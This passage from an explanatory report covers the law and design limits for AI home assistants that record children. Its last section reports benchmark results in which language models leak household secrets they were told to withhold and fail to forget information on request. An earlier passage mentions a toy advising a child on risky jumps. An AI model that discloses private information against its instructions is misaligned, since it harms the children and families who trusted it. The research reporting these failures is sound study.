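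COPPA also doesn't specify what a company should do when separated parents disagree. The father may consent to a speaker that the mother wants removed, and both are parents under the rule. Families can't sue under the Act, so they have to rely on the FTC or a state attorney general to bring a case. The case over Alexa came four years after the advocacy groups complained.

### State laws on teenagers, voices and faces

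New York's Child Data Protection Act, in force since June 20, 2025, covers users under 18. For those aged 13 to 17, a company may process personal data only with the teenager's own informed consent or when strictly necessary for certain purposes, such as providing something the teenager asked for. Product research and advertising don't count as necessary. For children under 13, the Act follows COPPA.

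If 15-year-old Ella lived in New York and used the assistant through her own account, she could refuse to let its maker use her conversations for research, but she couldn't stop her father from reading them. The New York Child Data Protection Act, which would give her the right to refuse, applies when a company knows that a user is a minor or when its service mainly targets minors. It may not cover a girl who only appears on the living-room camera. The state attorney general enforces the Act, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation.

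Illinois gives a child like Sam more protection, because its Biometric Information Privacy Act applies regardless of his age, whether he has an account or whether the company knows who he is. Before a company collects anyone's voiceprint or scan of face geometry, it must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. A parent can sign for a child. The company must also destroy the data when it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first.

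The Illinois law also lets people sue for $1,000 over a negligent violation or $5,000 over a reckless or intentional one. Since 2024, repeated scans of the same person by the same company have generally counted as a single violation, but the damages still give lawyers a reason to bring cases that a busy regulator might ignore. The law protects only biometric data. It excludes photographs, as the FTC noted in comparing state definitions, and would not cover a written summary of Sam's afternoon. Washington state's definition is narrower in one respect, because it refers to data that a company uses to identify a specific person.

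### Recording conversations at home

Wiretap law comes closest to limiting parents themselves. Federal law generally allows someone to record a private conversation if one participant consents, while about a dozen states require everyone's consent. A mother is a participant when she talks with her children in the kitchen, but not when she is at work and the assistant records them talking to a friend. These laws generally don't cover silent video.

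Some courts let a parent consent to recording on a child's behalf, a doctrine known as vicarious consent. In *Pollock v. Pollock* (1998), a mother had recorded her 14-year-old daughter's phone calls during a custody dispute. A federal appeals court held that a parent may consent for a child if the parent believes, in good faith and on objectively reasonable grounds, that the recording is necessary for the child's best interests. New York's highest court adopted a similar test in *People v. Badalamenti* (2016), where a father had recorded a man threatening the father's five-year-old son.

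Other courts have been stricter. In *State v. Christensen* (2004), a mother in Washington state used the base of a cordless phone to listen to her 14-year-old daughter's call with a boyfriend. Washington's supreme court held that this violated the state's privacy law, which requires the consent of everyone in the conversation and has no exception for parents.

Vicarious consent fits continuous monitoring poorly. Both *Pollock* and *Badalamenti* concerned a parent who feared a particular harm, whereas an assistant that records by default records whether or not anything is wrong. A mother who suspects a carer of hurting her child, who can't speak, would have a much better argument. A parent also can't consent for a visitor. If Ella and Nora talk in the kitchen in a state that requires everyone's consent, recording them could be illegal even if Ella's mother had a good reason. The result might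 depend on whether the girls could reasonably expect privacy in a room they knew had a microphone.

### Chatbot laws and proposed changes

California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, regulates companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take steps to prevent sexually explicit content. It must also have a procedure for responding to talk of suicide. People injured by a violation can sue.

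SB 243 exempts an ordinary voice-activated speaker only if it doesn't sustain a relationship across conversations or produce responses likely to stir the user's emotions. A speaker that played songs on request would clearly qualify. An assistant that remembers a child's bad week and asks about it on Monday might lose the exemption. The law deals mainly with what a chatbot tells a child and hardly addresses the recording of information about her.

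Lawmakers have proposed going further. In January 2026, a California senator introduced SB 867, which would temporarily ban toys that contain companion chatbots. In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would bar companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. These descriptions apply only to the bills as introduced, and later versions may differ substantially.

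COPPA 2.0, which senators reintroduced in March 2025, is the most relevant proposal for home assistants. As introduced, it would protect children and teenagers up to age 16 and let teenagers consent for themselves. It would also apply when a company's knowledge of a user's age is "fairly implied" by the circumstances. A company that sells summaries of children's activities would find it harder to argue that it didn't know it was recording a child.

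## What do European, British, Australian and international rules require?

European and British data protection law covers children of every age, including teenagers and visitors without accounts, who get little protection from COPPA. It restricts companies much more than parents, because what parents do at home is usually exempt. A British code expects companies to tell a child when a parent is monitoring her, and a draft Australian code would require them to. None of these rules gives a child a general right to refuse monitoring.

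### What the GDPR requires of a company

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the European Union since 2018, and the UK has its own, very similar version. Both cover personal data, which means any information about an identifiable person. Unlike COPPA, they apply whether or not the company knows it is recording a child, and they cover whatever a company infers. In the invented home, a clip that shows the face of Sam, the six-year-old visitor, is therefore personal data, and so is the assistant's wrong conclusion about Tom's stomach.

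A company needs a legal reason, called a lawful basis, for each use of personal data. For a home assistant, the likely ones are consent, a contract and legitimate interests. A contract with Tom's mother can cover what the company does for her, but Tom and Sam have no contract with the company. To rely on legitimate interests, the company must need the data for a genuine purpose, and the person's interests must not outweigh that purpose. A child's interests count for more here. Answering Sam's question would probably pass this test. Keeping the question for 18 months and training AI models on it, as Google's default settings allow for voice requests, would be much harder to justify.

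The GDPR is stricter about voiceprints and face templates that a company uses to recognise people, and usually requires explicit consent. Tom's mother can consent for Tom but not for Sam, and the speaker has to analyse Sam's voice before it can tell that he is a guest. In its 2020 guidelines on video devices, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, concluded that a hotel can't scan every guest's face to spot a few VIPs who have agreed to it unless the other guests agree too. By that reasoning, a company that runs voice or face recognition in a home would need consent from every visitor.

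A company must also collect only the data it needs for a purpose it has specified in advance, which is called data minimisation. A company that sells a seizure alarm has no reason to keep a family's dinner conversation. But the maker of a general assistant could define its purpose as answering whatever a parent may later ask, which would make almost any recording look necessary. A regulator would have good grounds to reject that purpose as too vague, but unless a regulator does so, minimisation may restrict a simple alarm more than an assistant that records everything.

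If a company relies on consent to offer an online service directly to a child, a parent must consent until the child reaches the age of digital consent. The GDPR sets this age at 16 but lets countries set it as low as 13. It is 16 in Germany and Ireland, 15 in France and 13 in the UK. A 14-year-old in London can agree to her own chatbot account, but this rule doesn't give her a say over a camera her parents bought for the living room.

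The GDPR defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates a person's health, interests, behaviour or similar characteristics. It also gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that software makes alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of its recitals adds that such decisions "should not concern a child", according to *Profiling*, a page from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). Recitals explain the law but aren't binding by themselves.

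This right would not have helped Ella much in the invented week. The assistant profiled her when it inferred that she had fallen out with Nora, but her mother would decide what to do about it. An assistant that contacted the emergency services by itself would come closer to making the kind of decision the GDPR restricts.

### Where the household exemption ends

The GDPR does not apply to what people do for purely personal or household reasons. If 15-year-old Ella objected to her father reading the assistant's summaries, she would normally have no GDPR claim against him. The company that supplies the assistant isn't exempt, so she could still complain about what it stores or ask it for a copy of her data.

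The leading case on this exemption concerned a camera on the outside of a house. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Data Protection Directive applies to a video recording* (2014), strangers had attacked František Ryneš and his family several times and broken their windows. Ryneš put up a camera that filmed the entrance to his house, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. One night in October 2007, someone broke a window with a catapult, and the footage led police to two suspects. One of them complained that Ryneš had filmed him without consent, and the Czech data protection office fined Ryneš.

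The Court read the exemption narrowly, holding that filming a public space with a camera pointed outwards from the home is not a purely household activity. But it also told the Czech courts to consider Ryneš's legitimate interest in protecting his family and property. A parent who loses the exemption therefore has to follow data protection law, but may still be monitoring lawfully.

The Court was interpreting the directive that came before the GDPR. A legal summary, *CJEU, judgment of 11 December 2014, C-212/13, Ryneš*, applies the same reasoning to the GDPR, even when only part of the picture shows a public area. A European parent whose doorbell camera describes the neighbours' children as they walk past would probably be outside the household exemption.

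Microphones can cause the same problem. In *Fairhurst v Woodard* (2021), an English county court found that a man had broken data protection law, partly because his security cameras could pick up conversations well beyond his property. Parents can also lose the exemption by publishing a recording. In *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption doesn't cover personal data posted online where anyone can see it, so a mother who posted a clip of Sam on a public page would have to follow the GDPR.

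These cases protect neighbours, strangers and people whose details end up online, but they do little for a child whose parents film her at home and keep the footage to themselves.

### The UK Children's Code

*Age appropriate design*, usually called the Children's Code, contains the ICO's main rules on children. It sets 15 standards for online services that people under 18 are likely to use. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account when they judge whether a company has complied with the UK GDPR, but a company that ignores a standard doesn't automatically break the law.

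Under the ICO's *Parental controls* standard, a company that lets parents monitor a child's online activity or track her location should give her an obvious sign, such as a lit icon, whenever this is happening. It should also explain the monitoring in a way that suits her age. Children under six should get audio or video, and children aged 10 to 12 should also get material they can use without an adult. From 13, the explanation should cover the balance between parents' and children's privacy rights. At every age, the company should tell parents about the child's right to privacy.

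The explanation may matter more than the icon. For example, the six-year-old boy who trusted Hello Barbie would not have learned from a light on the doll that his parent could listen.

The ICO set this standard because persistent monitoring by parents may weaken a child's sense of private space and affect how her identity develops. That is plausible, but no long-term study has tested it for home assistants. Telling the child is justified anyway, because it takes little effort and monitoring is most likely to damage trust when it is secret. In its *Parental controls* guidance for auditors, the ICO also suggests that companies remove the controls automatically when a child turns 18 and tell both the child and the parent.

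However, this standard covers only online activity and location. A child's questions to a speaker are online activity, but a quarrel in the living room is not, even if a camera sends her parents a description of it. For the quarrel, that leaves the ICO's standard on devices, *Connected toys and devices*, whose examples include home speakers and talking teddy bears. A company should use a signal such as a light to show when a device is filming or recording. While a speaker is waiting for its wake word, the company should show that the speaker is listening and collect no personal data. The family should be able to switch the connection off.

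A recording light works well on a speaker that records for a few seconds at a time, but on a camera that films all day the light is always on, so the family will probably stop noticing it.

Under the same standard, the ICO expects the default service, which occasional guests would get, to be suitable for all children. Google's filter for Gemini's answers appears to fall short because it works only for children with an enrolled voice. The code does not apply to devices that aren't connected to the internet and store all their data locally, since the company never has access to that data.

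Under the profiling standard, companies should switch profiling off by default unless they have a compelling reason to leave it on, taking account of the child's best interests. For example, a service could leave it on to remember that a disabled child needs subtitles. A company also doesn't have to offer an off switch if profiling is essential to the core service the child requested. The maker of a home assistant might argue that daily summaries are its core service, but the parent usually requests those.

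The ICO also lists timed notifications that respond to inactivity, which Bondu's follow-up messages resemble, among the things that may harm children's wellbeing.

### Recent British changes

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended UK data protection law, and all the changes are now in force, according to the ICO's audit guidance on connected toys. One change wrote part of the thinking behind the Children's Code into law. Companies designing online services that children are likely to use must now consider what *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online* calls "children's higher protection matters". These include children's different needs at different ages and stages of development, according to a briefing on Mondaq. A company would now find it harder to defend offering the same monitoring settings for a four-year-old and a 16-year-old.

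Other parts of the Act give companies more freedom. They may now let software make significant decisions about people in more situations if they offer safeguards such as human review. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. The ICO's profiling page still quotes the older rule. The Act also created a lawful basis for safeguarding children and vulnerable adults, and companies that use it don't have to weigh their interests against the person's. A company that alerts a parent to signs of suicide risk could probably rely on it.

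In June 2026, the ICO finished its guidance on smart products. ICO's *Setting out our expectations for the smart device industry* (2026) says the guidance covers informed consent, clear privacy information, and the tools people need to exercise their rights. The full *Guidance for consumer Internet of Things products and services* (2026) has a section on products that children are likely to use. Lewis Silkin's *ICO guidance on the Internet of Things* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the example of a smart thermostat whose owner agrees to an enormous privacy notice. Within days, the thermostat has built up a picture of the household's routine and is sending it to other companies. The owner could have read the notice, but a child in the same house may not know it exists.

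In January 2026, the ICO published an early report on AI agents, in which it stressed that organisations remain responsible for how the agents they build or use handle personal data. The report is not formal guidance and creates no special rules for agents in family homes.

### The EU AI Act and a child's feelings

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Since February 2025, it has banned AI that infers people's emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover homes, so parents can use a camera to judge from their daughter's face whether she is bored, although her school can't.

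The Act also defines emotion recognition narrowly, as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It treats the following three cases differently:

| What the assistant does at home | Is it emotion recognition under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Reports that a child is crying | No, if it only detects the sound |
| Concludes from her tone of voice that she is sad | Yes |
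| Concludes that she is sad from transcripts and from what she did that day | No |

All the conclusions in the invented week were of the last kind, so the Act's rules on emotion recognition would not have applied to them. The GDPR would still have applied to the company.

Emotion recognition that the Act doesn't ban counts as high-risk. Its makers will have to manage risks, test accuracy, provide for human oversight and consider whether the system could harm people under 18. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The later date could apply to some AI toys, but many toymakers assess their own products and may never have these duties.

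The Act also requires organisations that use emotion recognition to tell the people exposed to it. This duty falls on "deployers", a term that excludes anyone using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so a parent who turns on such a feature has no duty under the Act to tell their child.

One ban does apply at home. Companies may not sell AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age or disability if its purpose or effect is to distort people's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The European Commission's guidelines give the example of a toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. Miko 3's advice on where to jump from resembles this, though a single bad answer would be weaker evidence than a toy built around such challenges. The ban probably doesn't cover ordinary monitoring, because quietly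 recording a child doesn't distort her behaviour in the way the Act describes.

### Germany and the Cayla doll

In February 2017, Germany banned My Friend Cayla, a doll that answered children's questions through a phone app and an internet connection, because it could secretly record. The Federal Network Agency, the country's telecommunications regulator, ruled that the doll was an illegal concealed listening device. Its Bluetooth link had no password, so a stranger nearby could listen to or talk to a child through it.

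The agency applied a law against transmitters that look like everyday objects and can secretly record people. That law banned making, selling or owning one, so parents could not make the doll legal by consenting to it. The agency asked parents to destroy their dolls and said it didn't plan to take action against the parents.

In November 2017, the agency banned some children's smartwatches because parents could use an app to make the watch call them and listen in without the child or anyone nearby noticing. It said that some parents were using the watches to listen to teachers during lessons.

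Most home assistants would not fall under this law because they aren't disguised as other objects. An AI toy might, if it hides a microphone in a plush animal and can transmit without anyone noticing. The law protects everyone in the room, including a visiting child whose parents don't know about the toy. But it covers only concealed devices, so it doesn't apply to a visible camera that films the same children all day.

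### Australia's draft code

Australia's Children's Online Privacy Code was due by December 10, 2026. Its registration had not been announced by early December, so its content is known only from a draft released in March. According to *Children's Online Privacy Code*, a page from the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), the code will cover services that children are likely to use or that mainly concern children's activities. The page lists internet-connected consumer devices among its examples. Companies that break the code could face civil penalties.

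The OAIC's draft *Privacy (Children's Online Privacy) Code 2026* (2026) lists internet-connected baby monitors as one kind of service that concerns children's activities. If a service lets parents monitor a child's use of it or track the child's location, the draft would require the company to tell the child as soon as practicable after the monitoring starts. The company would have to use words suited to the child's age and take an approach that reasonably ensures the child knows.

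The OAIC's *Draft Explanatory Statement Exposure Draft Children's Online Privacy Code* justifies this duty in almost the same words as the ICO, so the two documents are not independent evidence that monitoring harms children's identity. The draft also has the same gap as the British standard. A mother who reads the questions her son asked a smart speaker is monitoring his use of the service, but a mother who asks a camera what he did after school probably isn't.

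Some of the draft's consent rules would help a child more than COPPA does. Parents consent for children under 15, but the company must then give the child a notice explaining what it will do with her information. Consent lasts at most 12 months, so a company that relied on it to keep notes about a four-year-old would have to ask again every year, which would give parents a regular chance to reconsider.

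The draft is less clear about whether a child can overrule her parents. Companies must tell her that she has a right to withdraw consent, but the section on withdrawal gives that right to the person who consented. Another rule requires companies to seek a younger child's agreement to some uses of her data, but only if she turned on the feature herself. According to the explanatory statement, a company doesn't need her agreement if a parent set up the account and has already consented, as would be the case for most children with a home assistant.

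Children of any age could also ask a company to destroy information about them, and the company would have to comply unless an exception applied, such as a serious threat to someone's safety. The explanatory statement cites a 2025 poll of 1,624 Australians aged 13 to 17, in which 92% supported such a right.

The draft also makes an exception that lets a child under 15 consent for herself if she is seeking legal or health-related support in connection with a parent. A girl like Amara, the invented 14-year-old with an abusive father, could use a support service without the company needing his permission.

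Under the draft, a company could by default collect and use only the information strictly necessary for its service, and any use would have to be consistent with the child's best interests. The draft does not ban profiling, but a child or parent could ask whether the company profiles the child to make automated decisions, and how. The final code could change any of these rules.

Australia has also passed a Digital Duty of Care law, which targets harmful online material and conduct rather than the recording of children at home. Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms* reports that the law covers AI chatbot providers and includes specific duties to protect under-18s. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Children's privacy code* (2026) came out in October and has sections on avoiding profiling and on "guided autonomy".

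### Children's rights under the UN Convention

The British and Australian regulators both base their monitoring rules partly on Article 16 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which protects children from arbitrary or unlawful interference with their privacy, family, home or correspondence. The Convention covers people under 18, and every UN member except the United States has ratified it. Another article recognises parents' right and duty to guide their children in a way that fits the child's "evolving capacities". Parents should therefore have less control over a 15-year-old than over a five-year-old.

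In 2021, the UN committee that oversees the Convention published General Comment 25, which explains how the Convention applies to digital technology. The committee said that parents' monitoring of a child's digital activity should be proportionate and fit her evolving capacities. It also warned that monitoring technology could stop a child from contacting a helpline or looking up something sensitive.

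Whether monitoring is proportionate depends on the danger, the child's age and whether something less intrusive would work. A message telling parents that their nine-year-old has come home would easily be proportionate. A daily digest of a 15-year-old's phone calls would be hard to justify without a specific and serious worry, and even then her parents could probably start by talking to her.

The committee was stricter about digital surveillance in general, which it said should not happen "routinely, indiscriminately or without the child's knowledge". Continuous monitoring is routine, and an assistant that records everyone in the room is fairly indiscriminate. However, the committee discussed parents separately and said only that their monitoring should be proportionate, which is a softer test. It also said governments should ban companies from profiling children of any age for commercial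 purposes.

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child binds governments, so a child can't file a complaint with the UN committee against her parents for using a camera. The committee's general comments aren't binding even on governments. In practice, the Convention helps her mainly when a national regulator or court uses it to interpret local law, as the ICO does when it treats hidden monitoring as a possible breach of both Article 16 of the Convention and the UK GDPR.

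### The rules compared

| Rules | Who is bound | Up to what age | Must the child be told about parental monitoring? | Is profiling limited? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR and UK GDPR | Companies and other organisations; parents are mostly exempt at home | All ages; parents consent for children below 13 to 16, depending on the country | No specific duty, but companies must explain how they use data | Yes, mainly for significant automated decisions |
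| UK Children's Code | Online services and connected devices that children are likely to use | Under 18 | Yes, with an obvious sign, for online activity and location | Off by default, with exceptions |
| EU AI Act | AI companies and professional users | All ages | No, if a parent is the one using the AI | No general limit; it bans harmful exploitation of age |
| Australia's draft code | Online services that children are likely to use or that concern their activities | Under 18; parents consent below 15 | Yes, for use of the service and location | Only what is strictly necessary by default |
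| UN Convention and General Comment 25 | Governments | Under 18 | Surveillance should not happen without the child's knowledge | Governments should ban it for commercial purposes |
| COPPA (United States) | Operators of online services | Under 13 | No | Only indirectly, through consent and deletion |

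## What limits should be built into an assistant that lives with children?

The law leaves most decisions about a child's privacy at home to the parent who sets up the assistant and the company that designs it. In a shared room, the most effective limit is to store almost nothing about anyone. The assistant should still tell parents about serious danger, but tell them less about everyday matters as a child grows up. Instructing the language model to keep a child's secrets is not enough, because 2026 models reveal private information to the wrong person fairly often.

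### Three parties with different interests

The parent owns the account and mostly wants to know that the child is safe. The company runs the model and wants a product that parents keep paying for, which recordings of children could help improve. The child, whom both observe, wants songs and homework help, and sometimes wants to keep things from both of them. Because she isn't the customer, designers have little commercial reason to put her first.

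In *AI For Privacy in Smart Homes*, Albayaydh, Flechais and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 users, developers, designers and regulators about how AI tools could protect privacy at home. They suggest such a tool could adjust permissions as a household changes, for example when children gain more autonomy, which would help with settings that otherwise stay the same for ten years. But the company would write the rules for these adjustments and the parent could probably reverse them, so the child would still depend on both.

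### Contextual integrity in the kitchen

In 2004, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. *IDP-Bench* (2026) summarises it as the idea that privacy depends on whether a flow of information fits the social norms of its context. The theory describes each flow by its sender, its recipient, its subject (the person the information is about), the type of information and the rule under which it is shared. For instance, a patient can tell a doctor about a rash, but the doctor can't tell the patient's boss.

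Suppose Ella, from the invented home, is now 13. Alone in the kitchen, she asks the speaker whether it is normal that her periods haven't started. That evening her father asks the assistant how her day went, and its answer includes her question.

| Element | Ella asks the speaker | The assistant tells her father |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ella | The assistant |
| Recipient | The assistant and the company that runs it | Her father |
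| Subject | Ella | Ella |
| Type of information | A question about her health | The same question |
| Rule of transmission | She asks in order to get an answer | Parents can see whatever the assistant has stored |

Ella agreed, at most, to the first flow. If her father had been in the kitchen, he would also have heard the question, but she would have seen him and could have waited to ask it.

The theory doesn't settle every case, because some girls would expect their parents to know and families have no long-standing norms about kitchen speakers. Nissenbaum favored established norms by default, but she allowed a new practice to replace them if it served the purpose of the context better. Ella's father could argue that a health question should reach the person who can take her to a doctor. But once girls learn that the speaker reports their questions, they will probably stop asking, and then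 Ella gets no answer and her father learns nothing. This prediction fits what most of the Scottish children said they would do if relatives could hear them.

### Limits on what the device records and keeps

If the device processes audio at home, the company holds much less data that its staff, a hacker or a buyer could see if the company failed and was sold. The hardware costs more, and a small model on a speaker makes more mistakes than a large one in a data centre. Local processing also doesn't stop a parent from reading the record. The limit has to cover text as well as audio, because a device could analyse the sound at home and still upload a written summary.

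Recording only on request would keep quarrels and overheard conversations out of the record, but a child having a seizure can't ask for help. A family that needs an alarm could use a separate detector that listens for one kind of event, reports whether it happened, and discards the sound.

This limit also depends on the assistant staying silent until someone speaks to it, which the newest voice models do badly. *MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on conversations in which people were talking only to one another. Gemini 3.1 Pro spoke in 21.5% of the English cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48.2%. A button to activate the assistant would be more reliable than the model's judgement, but small children and some disabled children couldn't use it.

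Deleting recordings quickly limits the damage from other failures, because a deleted recording can't be leaked. The assistant could delete the recording of an ordinary request within minutes of answering it. The main drawback is lost evidence. A parent can't check a mistaken alert without the original recording, and a child who can't speak may need footage of a carer who hurt her. The assistant could therefore keep recordings linked to an alert for about a week and delete everything else.

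Deletion often misses copies, as when Amazon deleted recordings but kept some transcripts. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of assistants built for a single user, found that deletion and access controls did not always work consistently for different users of a shared memory. A rule requiring deletion should cover transcripts, notes and summaries as well as recordings.

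### Limits on memory and inference

An assistant with no lasting memory about minors could not build up a profile of a child over the years. It would be less convenient, because Tom would have to repeat that he hates fish, and it could be a hardship for a child who needs short sentences or subtitles. A reasonable exception is a short list of preferences that both the child and the parent can read, with no observations of what the child did. The limit also has to cover notes about adults, since the false stomach problem in the invented week came partly from the mother's shopping list.

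*Families' Vision of Generative AI Agents for Household Safety* (2025) proposes a looser arrangement in which a family has several agents, such as a tutor, a therapist and a household manager, each with a separate memory. The therapist would ask the teenager for permission before passing anything on to the household manager. This arrangement keeps the tutor useful. However, a teenager may agree just to end the conversation. If she refuses, her parents should not learn that she was asked.

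A ban on sensitive inference would stop the assistant from drawing conclusions about a child's mood, health, sexuality or friendships. It would have prevented the false story about Ella and Nora, but it could also hide an early sign that a child has stopped eating. For the ban to work, the assistant must keep such conclusions out of its memory and also decline questions like "Has Ella seemed unhappy lately?", because a model can infer the answer on the spot from harmless entries. A parent could still copy those entries into another chatbot, so the ban works best when the assistant stores few of them.

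### Limits on secrecy and reuse

An assistant should have no setting that hides monitoring from the child, because secret monitoring is the kind most likely to damage trust when the child discovers it. The drawback is that a parent with a specific suspicion, for example that a carer is hitting a child, couldn't use the assistant to monitor secretly. That parent may have good reason to hide a camera, within the recording laws, but this is a poor reason to build a hidden mode into every family's speaker.

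Ending covert monitoring also requires a sign that the child understands, which British guidance already calls for with some kinds of monitoring. The assistant could say aloud that a parent can read the child's request. A spoken notice informs a child better than a light does, but it becomes tiresome and may deter a child who needs help. Designers could test a sign by asking children afterwards who can hear them. If most six-year-olds answer incorrectly, the sign has failed, even if adults find it clear.

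*Your Home Remembers* (2026) describes a prototype assistant that answers questions about past conversations at home. The prototype shows people when it is recording and lets them stop it, delete entries and inspect the source of an answer. For use in real homes, the paper also calls for informed consent from all participants, private modes and persistent recording notifications. Consent from everyone would be hard to obtain in a home where children's friends often visit, which is another reason not to store those conversations at all.

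The last limit, and the hardest for a family to verify, is that the company should not train models or choose advertisements using material it collects for parents to see. Otherwise it gains from every extra hour of monitoring and has a reason to encourage it. A company that needs children's speech to improve its recognition software could pay families who volunteer to make recordings.

### What parents should hear, and when

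Medicine already has a graded rule for keeping a child's confidence. In *Gillick* (1985), Britain's highest court held that a doctor may give contraceptive advice to a girl under 16 without her parents' knowledge if she is mature enough to understand what it involves. A speaker can't assess maturity as a doctor can, so an assistant would need a cruder rule based on age and danger, such as this one:

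| Age | Everyday matters | A serious worry, but no immediate danger | Immediate danger to life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 8 | Parents can ask about safety and daily care | Tell a parent | Tell a parent at once |
| 8 to 12 | Parents can see the kinds of things she asks about, but not her words | Tell the child first, then a parent | Tell a parent at once |
| 13 to 15 | Private | Encourage her to tell an adult; tell a parent if the worry continues | Tell a safe adult at once, naming only the type of danger |
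| 16 to 17 | Private | Offer help; tell someone if she agrees | Tell a safe adult at once, naming only the type of danger |

Under this rule, if Ella asked about her periods at 13, the assistant would keep her question private and could suggest that she talk to a parent or a doctor. If she said she had swallowed a bottle of painkillers, it would alert an adult immediately. If she had skipped lunch for three weeks, it would first encourage her to tell someone.

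The case of the skipped lunches conflicts with the limit on memory, because an assistant that forgets everything can't tell that a worry has continued. As a compromise, the assistant could keep a count of serious concerns for 30 days without keeping the child's words. The age boundaries are also arbitrary. A mature 12-year-old might deserve more privacy than an impulsive 14-year-old, and some disabled teenagers need closer supervision for longer. Parents could move a child to a different row, as long as the assistant tells the child about the change.

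Most alerts about rare dangers are false, as the earlier calculation showed, so the middle column should require stronger evidence than the last one. The middle column should also include signs of sexual exploitation. An adult would worry at once about a 13-year-old who asks how to hide an online friend from her parents, though she may see nothing wrong.

### OpenAI's rule for teenagers

OpenAI's parental controls for ChatGPT follow part of this rule. A parent who links accounts can't read the teenager's conversations, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide a transcript. In its current form, the help page from OpenAI lists three reasons for notifying a parent:

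- Reviewers identify a serious self-harm concern.
- Reviewers identify behaviour that may be associated with disordered eating and could signal a health concern.
- OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

The first notices date from 2025. *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off* (Moon, 2026) reported the notices about violence in July 2026, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) announced those about eating disorders in August.

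These notices largely match the last column of the table. They reveal little, and the controls end when ChatGPT identifies the user as 18 or older. But the rules are the same at 13 as at 17. The help page also doesn't describe any warning to the teenager before a notice goes out, though adults who use Trusted Contact do get one.

OpenAI's default for reusing teenagers' conversations is less protective. On the current help page, the setting that lets the company use them to improve its models is on by default, although a parent can turn it off. An earlier version, *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, listed it as off. Either the default changed or one of the pages was wrong. If the current page is right, OpenAI may by default improve its models with conversations that it won't show to parents.

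### When the parent may be the danger

Teenagers can't use OpenAI's Trusted Contact, but its design shows how an assistant could alert someone other than a parent. A similar system for teenagers could let a girl with a violent father pick her aunt. According to OpenAI, the adult whom the user picks must accept an invitation within a week. Trained reviewers check each case, and the contact gets only the general reason for concern, without any of the conversation.

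Extending this choice of contact to children would create two problems. First, an abuser outside the family could persuade a child to choose him. Limiting the choice to certain people, such as a school counsellor or a relative whom the child's school already knows, would reduce that risk. Second, a father who found his sister's name in the settings would know that his daughter didn't trust him. If every child's account came with an alternative contact, such as a children's helpline, having one would reveal nothing.

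The assistant should use the alternative contact when a child says she is afraid of the parent who would normally receive the alert. Some teenagers will say this because they are angry about a curfew, but an unnecessary phone call from a counsellor does much less harm than alerting a violent parent. The child should also know in advance that a counsellor may have a legal duty to report suspected abuse. An aunt who lives two hours away can't help with an overdose, so the assistant would need to contact emergency services as well.

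### Can a language model keep a secret?

All these rules assume that the assistant can keep information from the wrong person. Researchers have tested this often since 2025, and the results are poor. *GateMem* (2026) includes 23 invented households whose members share one assistant. Each conversation has more than 200 turns, and hidden test questions come during or after it. In a third of the 552 household questions, the person asking has a right to the answer. In another third, the assistant should withhold something, and in the rest, someone has already asked it to forget the information. The table shows five of the six models tested, each with the full conversation history in its prompt.

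| Model | Answered properly | Failed to withhold | Failed to forget | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.8% | 11.4% | 12.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 24.5% | 14.7% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 65.8% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 29.5% |

The combined score is U × (1 − A) × (1 − F), where U is the share answered properly and A and F are the two failure rates. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 0.853 × 0.821 × 0.978 = 0.685. Multiplying prevents a model from scoring well by refusing everything or answering everything.

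Spoken conversation gives similar results. In one example from Xiong and colleagues, a parent quietly asks the kitchen assistant to order a birthday present, and the daughter later asks what is in the parcel. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on such tests in English, getting 85.4% fully correct. Not every failure was a leak, because the assistant also had to carry out legitimate requests. Better microphones won't solve the problem, because the two Gemini models still failed 10% to 22% of the tests on secrets and on who may authorise an action when Xiong and colleagues replaced the sound with a transcript that named each speaker.

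Newer models do not solve the problem either. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) gave models strict privacy instructions and tested them on 265 invented workplace situations, each of which could be solved without revealing anything inappropriate. When one agent held everybody's information and gathered material for a task, GPT-6 Astra included 19.3% of the facts it should have left out, and Claude Fable 5.1 included 40.3%. These figures count a fact if it appeared in any of three attempts, so the rates for a single attempt would be lower.

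In the same tests, GPT-5.6 Sol almost never included personal facts unrelated to the task (0.2%), but it included 35.7% of the private details attached to a fact it needed. At home, a mother might ask whether Ella is free on Tuesday at four. The correct answer is "no", but a model that includes attached details would add that Ella is seeing the school counsellor.

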